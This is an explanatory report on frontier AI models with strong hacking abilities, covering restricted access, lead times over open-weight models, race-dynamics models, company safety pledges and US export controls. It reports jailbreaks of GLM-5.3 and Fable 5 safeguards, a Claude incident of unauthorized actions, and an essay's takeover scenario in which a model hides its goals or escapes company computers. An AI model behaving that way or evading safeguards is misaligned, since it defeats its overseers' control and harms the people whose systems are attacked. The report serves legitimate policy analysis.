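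A provider can also give different people different permissions. It might let a hospital's security team search for flaws in the hospital's software but refuse the same request from a stranger. The drawback is that a private company decides whom to trust, and it may deny access to a capable defender it has never heard of.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described some of these flaws in detail, and the model had found nearly all of those without human guidance.

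One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting a problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The developers had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement.

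Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

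Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model without permission since the day of the announcement, through an outside contractor's systems. They had reportedly not used it for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The case shows that structured access depends on the security of every partner and supplier, but Anthropic could at least cut these users off.

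OpenAI gave many more defenders access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, begun in February 2026, asks individuals to prove their identity and lets companies apply for whole teams. Those accepted get fewer refusals for security work. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it offered them a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less.

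Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by June OpenAI had made a newer version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive still, and that it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key tests. A broad programme reaches small security teams that Glasswing left out, but it is also more likely to admit an impostor. Anthropic has since broadened access too, and security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels since October.

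### What defenders fixed

In an update on 22 May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Progress was much slower with open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain such programs, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the usual 90 days before disclosure and that developers fix some flaws without announcing it. But it admitted that the model was adding work to an overloaded system. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

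By November the 90 days had long passed for those first reports, but few fixes had been recorded. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software. On 2 November the record listed 37,966 findings, only 217 of them marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

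*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the figure of 217 as the project's result, which is misleading. The record does not seem to include what partners fixed in their own products, and Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed that figure. The record also seems incomplete for open-source software, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it too has a commercial interest in the subject.

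More than 1,600 of the findings were duplicates of flaws that someone else had already reported. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, others could discover at least some of this knowledge without Mythos Preview. If defenders could find these flaws, some attackers probably could too, so leaving a flaw unfixed was risky even while Anthropic kept the model to itself.

Some experts doubt that the model was special. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Axios reported that researchers could find many of the same bugs without it. If the doubters are right, holding the model back kept little from attackers and gave defenders little advantage. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview was better than Anthropic's earlier model, and independent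 tests found a large improvement in its ability to carry out attacks. Neither result shows how it compared with a weaker model combined with good security tools.

The low number of fixes also suggests that lack of access to the best model was often not the main obstacle. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks through an Anthropic security product. Anthropic explained that these companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for volunteers.

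### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's researchers had been using Mythos Preview internally since 24 February. For everyone else, similar abilities arrived over the next seven months.

| Date in 2026 | What became available | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, to selected organisations | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as a hosted model | 16 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, as a hosted model | 63 |
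| Late August | The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | About 143 |
| 4 November | The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

The UK AI Security Institute says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. A rival's model with a comparable jump was therefore on the market 16 days after Anthropic announced that it was holding Mythos Preview back. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model open to the public, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026). A US government order soon took it off the market for almost three weeks.

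The lead time lasts until people can get the same ability without safeguards, so GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, which both came with safeguards, did not end it. Anthropic thinks it ended with GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards.

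That would make the lead nearly five months. But GLM-5.3 may have been weaker than Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so the comparison is with models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview was announced. K3.1 Pro is a safer end point because it matched the newer Mythos 5 in the institute's tests. Using it makes the lead about seven months.

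In early June Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 appeared less than three months later. Only one or two companies had such models by then, so the prediction was not wrong, but a defender who relied on having at least six months would have been unprepared.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also held its model back, delaying the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* had described checking, reporting and fixing each flaw as a slow process, and Anthropic's May update says that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. At that pace, Z.ai's partners had time for little more than one round of repairs. By contrast, according to *GLM-5.3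 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require registration for their strongest hacking models.

### How far open-weight models trail

These two open-weight models are part of a wider pattern. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how long before each open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as well. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on a general index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days. It grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

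Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. This matters a lot for a model like Mythos Preview, because the method ignores any period when only selected organisations had access. K3.1 Pro came out about two months after the public model it matched in general ability, but about five months after the restricted Mythos 5, which it matched at hacking.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on hacking alone in July. The model was closer to the frontier on short tasks that each test one skill than on long attacks against a simulated network. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the same model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

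Other estimates compare models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that does this for hacking, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar estimate for general tasks.

| Estimate | Ability compared | How far open-weight models trail |
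|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | General | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

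Most of these estimates fall between four and seven months. The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them.

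A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Lyptus Research found that since 2024, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months. Open-weight models lag the best closed models by the same 5.7 months, so the tasks they can complete are about half as long. If progress sped up and the lag stayed at 5.7 months, the difference in ability would grow.

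### The institute's test networks

AISI's tests on simulated company networks show how much can change within one such gap. One network, "The Last Ones", requires a model to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, and by late May it had also completed the other test network AISI had at the time.

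AISI then built harder ones. In December it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Nobody had planted a way in, and both models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

A model therefore beat the hardest test about eight months after one first beat the easier test. Nobody was defending the networks, as in the tests of K3.1 Pro, and a setup error in December gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests the models had improved a great deal. By contrast, Lyptus Research estimates that GPT-2 could manage hacking tasks that take a person about 30 seconds.

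This makes it harder to judge what holding back Mythos Preview achieved. By the time attackers could download a comparable model, selected defenders were already using better ones. Whether that protected everyone else depends on how quickly the defenders' fixes reached them.

### Cheaper computing helps followers and leaders

In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why AI abilities spread while the leading developers stay ahead. Chips become cheaper and training methods become more efficient, so training a model with a given ability costs less every year and more groups can afford it. The same improvements also let the richest developers train stronger models than before, so they usually reach new abilities first.

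The cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell by almost 99% in five years. The Brown students needed about $50,000 worth of computing in 2019. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same size and similar quality for $672.

Suppose that training a model able to break into company networks costs $800 million today, and that the cost halves every year. Only the leading company can pay for it now. A rival with $100 million has to wait three years, and a criminal group with $6.25 million has to wait seven.

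If the leader spends another $800 million in the third year, the money buys eight times as much effective computing power as it did at the start. The rival has caught up only with the leader's old model, so the leader could use its new one to find and fix flaws before the rival's model finds them.

If the cost halves every six months instead of every year, the rival needs only 18 months to catch up instead of three years, even though the leader still has eight times its budget. Defenders then have half as long to prepare for each new ability.

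Publishing weights makes a much bigger difference for the criminal group. If the rival publishes its model in the third year, the group gets the model four years before it could have paid for the training. If nobody published weights, and nobody stole or distilled the model, the leader's decision to hold back would delay the group by the full seven years. The rival's decision matters just as much as the leader's, because publishing ends the group's wait.

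Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that leading developers should test for new dangers and share what they learn, because they will usually encounter those dangers first, and that governments should prepare defences before the same abilities become widely available. This works for hacking if defenders can use the warning to fix software, but it works less well for an ability that has no good defence. If someone could use an old model to create a dangerous virus, the leading developer's better model might not stop it from spreading.

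### The case against delay

Holding a model back has a drawback that lead times do not measure. While a company withholds a model, its staff can keep using it, including to build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, warns that this widens the gap between what AI companies have and what everyone else knows about. It recommends against delaying a public release unless the company also slows down development and its own use of the model.

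The author mainly worries about an AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes control for its own ends or for a small group of people. Suppose a company uses a secret model to automate its research, and the model has goals that nobody intended. The model could pass these goals on to a more capable successor. Careful testing before the successor's public release might be too late, because the successor could hide its goals, influence the decision to release it or escape from the company's computers.

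Earlier public releases would let more people see what AI can do and press for action before that point. Outside researchers could study stronger models, and power would be less concentrated in the company. The author thinks that giving access only to selected partners, as Project Glasswing did, misses most of these benefits. If a model can automate AI research, the author would even prefer that the company release it publicly before using it for its own research.

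The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse over the following weeks or months, but doubts that it does so over several years. If the public gets each improvement soon after it happens, defenders can adjust gradually. A long delay followed by a large jump could leave them worse prepared. The essay argues that Mythos Preview posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe and that Anthropic should have released it soon after training.

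That is a much lower standard than most hospitals or banks would choose. A model too weak to cause a global catastrophe can still help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. In May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. It released Fable 5 less than three weeks later, presumably after improving its own safeguards. In November, it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

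The essay's author thinks perhaps the strongest objection to a release is that it helps rival developers, who can use the model in their own research or train on its answers. This speeds up AI development and shrinks the leader's advantage, though safeguards against using the model for AI research might reduce these effects. The author also concedes that delaying public releases could get companies and governments used to the idea of slowing down, and so lead them to delay internal use as well.

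One reader commented that the risk of a takeover is probably much greater from models that companies use internally than from those they release. If so, limits on internal use would address the danger more directly than a quick public release. A company that holds a model back from the public could avoid widening the gap if it also stopped using the model for its own research, but Anthropic did not do this with Mythos Preview.

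Z.ai objects to restricted access for a different reason. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company argues advanced defence tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to the chosen customers of a few companies. Anthropic partly agrees. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, and Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by then.

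Z.ai responded by publishing the weights, which gives attackers the same tools. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, one critic of open release replied that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics within a week. The argument in *Beware delaying public deployment* does not require published weights, since all its examples are hosted models.

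## A model of the race between developers, and the companies' safety pledges

A company that holds a model back, or spends longer on its safeguards, may lose customers and its lead to a rival that does neither. A short 2013 paper describes this pressure with a mathematical model, which also shows how a release could make AI more dangerous even if nobody misuses the released system.

### Two teams and one prize

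In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winning team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster.

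Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to another. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the second team could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.7. Winning that way would be worth about 0.7 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5. The second team would therefore cut its precautions, and the leader would have to cut its own to stay ahead.

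| Leader's safety | Safety at which the second team draws level | Value to the second team of winning there | Value to it of letting the leader win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Once the leader's safety falls to 0.6, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety further. The leader can stop there, because going lower would only add risk.

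The general rule takes one more step. Call the leader's safety s, its lead L and the enmity e. The second team can win by going just below s − L, which is worth s − L to it. Losing is worth s × (1 − e). Cutting corners pays only if s − L is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > L/e. The leader can therefore keep this much safety without inviting a challenge:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and L/e

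Armstrong and colleagues give this result for teams that know each other's abilities. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 gives a safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can choose complete safety.

### What a release does to the lead

Suppose the leader publishes something that raises the second team's ability by 0.2, cutting the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1. The leader still wins, but the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80% because the leader takes fewer precautions with a competitor close behind. This happens even though nobody has removed a safeguard or copied anything.

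In the race model, the leader would never make such a release, because the release would worsen its own prospects too. Real companies release their systems for reasons the model leaves out, such as revenue.

The same release could also make the race safer in some ways. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology may build trust and so reduce enmity. But with a lead of only 0.1, enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.17 to keep the leader's safety at 0.6, which is a lot to expect from one release.

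A release could also reduce how much ability developers give up for safety. In the paper, each unit of safety reduces a team's ability by one unit. If the leader published a method that cut this loss to a third for both teams, the second team would have to give up three times as much safety to gain the same amount of ability. The leader could then keep its safety at 0.6 despite the smaller lead. LawZero's guardrail could have this effect if it only slightly reduces the ability of the agents companies already sell.

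Competitors can also judge a company's strength from its releases, and Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that such knowledge can add to the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and abilities anywhere between 0 and 0.4, the paper's formulas give a 60% chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, 82% if each team knows only its own, and 73% if everyone knows everything. With five teams instead of two, the chance in this last case rises to 87%, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. Releasing weights that let newcomers join the race could therefore increase the risk even if none of them wins.

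### Assumptions that may fail

These percentages illustrate the direction of an effect and are not forecasts. The model's most important assumption for judging releases is that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a losing team's AI does no harm, however carelessly the team built it. But the usual worry about releases is that someone well behind the leader will do the damage, which the model doesn't cover.

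The model also leaves out most malicious actors, such as a terrorist who wants a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, so no team would rather have a disaster than see a rival succeed.

The modeled race also has only one finish line, whereas real companies sell one AI model after another. A company that is two months late with one can still make money and catch up with the next. Companies have less reason to take risks if losing doesn't mean losing everything.

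Safety also does not always cost as much as the paper assumes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. That is expensive, but a company can pay it and stay in business, and some customers will prefer a system that is less likely to damage their networks.

Finally, the model assumes that every team knows how dangerous its choices are. Real developers disagree about the danger, and an overconfident one may take large risks even without pressure from competitors. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of these limitations, including that the model leaves out uncertainty about abilities and outcomes, and teams that dislike some rivals more than others.

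### Two states that can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a version of the race that is relevant to releases. Two states compete to use a risky new technology, and either can wait until it understands the technology better. In each round, a state may learn more by chance. It then decides whether to wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. Using a more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both states. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

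When the weaker state catches up, the danger can rise or fall, depending on how that state would otherwise have behaved. If enmity is moderate, or the state is too far behind to have much chance of winning, it waits. Catching up then increases the danger, because it gives the state technology worth using. But if enmity is high and the state's existing technology might win, it gambles on that technology at once. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the state can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

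Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck might not risk being caught cheating, and those far behind give up. A runner somewhat behind can still win, but only by taking a shortcut.

Both papers find that more enmity never makes the race safer, but they disagree about close races. When teams know each other's abilities, Armstrong and colleagues find that a smaller lead never increases the leader's safety, while Stafford and colleagues find that the effect depends on the follower. Stafford and colleagues' model fits the worry about releases better in one respect, because the follower can cause the disaster as well as the leader.

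In the GovAI model, the follower catches up by learning things that make the technology both more powerful and safer to use. A company that downloads weights gets the ability but not much of the understanding, so the reassuring result applies better to published safety research than to published weights.

Even safety research can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, with fairly low enmity, both states use their most powerful version immediately if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle into a safer pattern of waiting or using the weaker version. Research that lowers the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% may therefore make the whole race more dangerous. This effect, known as risk compensation, resembles the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe for a single developer.

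Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety improvement until it is large enough to outweigh this effect. Or they could make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over the more dangerous one. When enmity between states is high, there is less reason to wait, since states would use the dangerous version anyway.

Something similar could happen with models that companies now withhold. Better misuse filters will probably lead Anthropic to release some of these models. The public will be safer only if the filters prevent more harm than the wider access causes.

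### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, allow for competitive pressure. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, it promises to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

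Because of the promise to stay more protective, two companies that adopt the clause cannot drag each other down step by step, as the teams do in the 2013 paper. Suppose the first company's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and the second's score 5. The first may go down to just above 5, but the second then has no excuse to go lower, because its rival is still more protective.

If a third company without such a rule releases a dangerous system with safeguards at 2, the other two may still lower theirs almost to 2. A careless release can therefore weaken safeguards on hosted models that far more people use.

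OpenAI's promise not to add meaningfully to the overall risk should limit the fall, but OpenAI itself would judge whether an increase is meaningful. Like DeepSeek's tiers, the promise could also miss small increases that add up.

The clause may not last much longer. In August 2026 Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the framework's highest level for hacking, "Critical". OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September. *Path to Astra* rated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model and linked to the April 2025 announcement that contains the clause.

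### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model that crossed certain danger thresholds. According to PC Gamer, it now promises to put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations, and explain how it is handling risks. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

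The 2013 race model can be used to test this claim. If the leader stops, the second company becomes the leader, and its safety depends on how close behind it the third company is. The table uses an enmity of 0.5 throughout.

| Abilities of the three companies | Leader's safety if nobody stops | New leader's safety if the first company stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
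| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Anthropic's claim holds in the first case, where a company with a comfortable lead leaves the race to two closely matched rivals. In the second case a pause makes no difference, and in the third it removes the danger completely. The current situation looks most like the second case, since the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other. So to show that its pause would make the world less safe, Anthropic has to argue that it is more careful than its rivals would be in the same position. The race model cannot be used to test this claim, because it assumes that all teams have the same motives.

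By June, Anthropic was saying that a pause by one company would change which company leads without giving society the wider discussion it needs. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic warned that training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

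Yet Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work in 2026 without such an agreement. After three incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic stopped hacking tests of unreleased models by outsiders and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI interrupted training of its most capable models in September.

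The companies were therefore able to pause despite competition. But the pauses were short and covered only part of their work, and at least Anthropic's followed incidents that had embarrassed it. A company has selfish reasons to stop when its models have just broken into other people's systems. Stopping for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone is harder, and competitors would learn more about whether a company will do so from a binding promise than from a few voluntary pauses.

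### The announcements of 30 November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause of this second kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He also announced the pause on general releases of new models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This wait is a small step towards the limits on internal use that *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends.

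StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". Amodei's reason is that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on AI progress. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors are still training.

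However, the estimate leaves out the delay's possible security benefits. If someone stole the weights of Anthropic's next model, Anthropic would immediately lose its lead, so six weeks spent improving security could protect months of lead time. Whether it does depends on what Anthropic's staff fix by January, which outsiders cannot yet judge.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes two principles from the proposal. One would set "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes, and the other would require companies to show "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each new threshold.

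OpenAI's reason is similar to Anthropic's. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, whereas shared rules would let each developer know what its competitors have to do.

In the race model, this kind of agreement helps both sides. With the same lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, an open race is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the second team. If both had to choose complete safety, those values would rise to 1 and 0.5. The second team would still be tempted to cheat, because dropping its safety to just below 0.7 would win the race and be worth nearly 0.7 to it. An agreement therefore needs a way to detect cheating, as Anthropic pointed out in June.

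OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity is a single number, so it is easy to compare, but it can miss dangerous skills. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill grew with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks rather than good predictions of text.

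The proposal does not set the first threshold or explain how a company would pass the first check, on how well people can monitor a model. Downes read it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh, since agreed checks could slow companies even without a final limit. But evolving limits could also rise whenever a company gets close to them, and so far no competitor has to obey them.

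### The argument for staying ahead

If several developers will build powerful AI anyway, it seems better for a careful one to build it first. That developer can find dangers early, warn others and use its systems for defence. If it drops out, developers who take fewer precautions will still build the same technology. Amodei adds that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

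The writer Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, compared AI development to a race through a minefield. Everyone wants to be in front, but anyone who runs too fast may step on a mine, which would endanger all the runners. A careful runner has to be fast enough that others cannot overpower it, but slow enough to avoid the mines. The comparison is better than a simple race because the leader can also tell the others where the mines are, agree with them to slow down, or help stop someone who is about to step on one. For releases, it suggests publishing evidence of danger widely, while guarding the weights and methods that would help a reckless developer catch up.

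Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that precautions are compatible with success and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. He rejects the description of it as "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". When new employees say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. The strategy could work, and its success would contradict the assumption that safety only slows a team down. But Amodei admits that it works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

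The main problem with the argument is that every developer can make it. Suppose two companies each think that their own system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the other's has a 20% chance. Rushing raises these figures to 12% and 24%. If only one company rushes, it finishes first 80% of the time. If both rush or neither does, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the overall risk of disaster as either company would calculate it.

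| | The other company is careful | The other company rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This company is careful | 15% | 21.2% |
| This company rushes | 13.6% | 18% |

To each company, rushing seems to make the world safer whatever the other does. So both rush, and each estimates the risk at 18%, compared with 15% if both had been careful. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or dishonest, as long as each believes it is the more responsible of the two. Karnofsky warned that developers would easily be biased towards believing this.

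Some differences in how much care developers take are real, though, and tests can measure them, as Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3's safeguards with Claude's did. Independent tests of this kind would make the argument more convincing for some companies than for others. But they could not show how a company will behave when a rival is about to overtake it, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise because of what its rivals might do.

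The argument also depends on which danger seems worse. People who mainly fear a dictatorship or a criminal group have a reason to want a responsible company in front, while people who mainly fear that developers will lose control of their own systems have a reason to want every company to slow down, including the responsible one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

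Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down for long enough and still stay ahead. The AI Futures Project would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, even these critics would accept part of the argument for staying ahead, and would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race.

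## Government rules and proposals for who may have access

A government can bind every developer on its territory, while an agreement between AI companies binds only the companies that join it. A government can also reach some foreign developers by controlling what they buy or sell there. By late 2026 the United States, the European Union and China all had rules for AI models in force or in draft. All three have far more control over hosted models than over weights that people have already downloaded.

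### The United States: voluntary tests and a forced withdrawal

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary system for the strongest models. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to qualify. Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or publishing models. Because the tests cover only hacking, the system would not include a model that was dangerous mainly in biology.

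Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

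Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk beyond what weaker models already posed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report can repeat the comparison.

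The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

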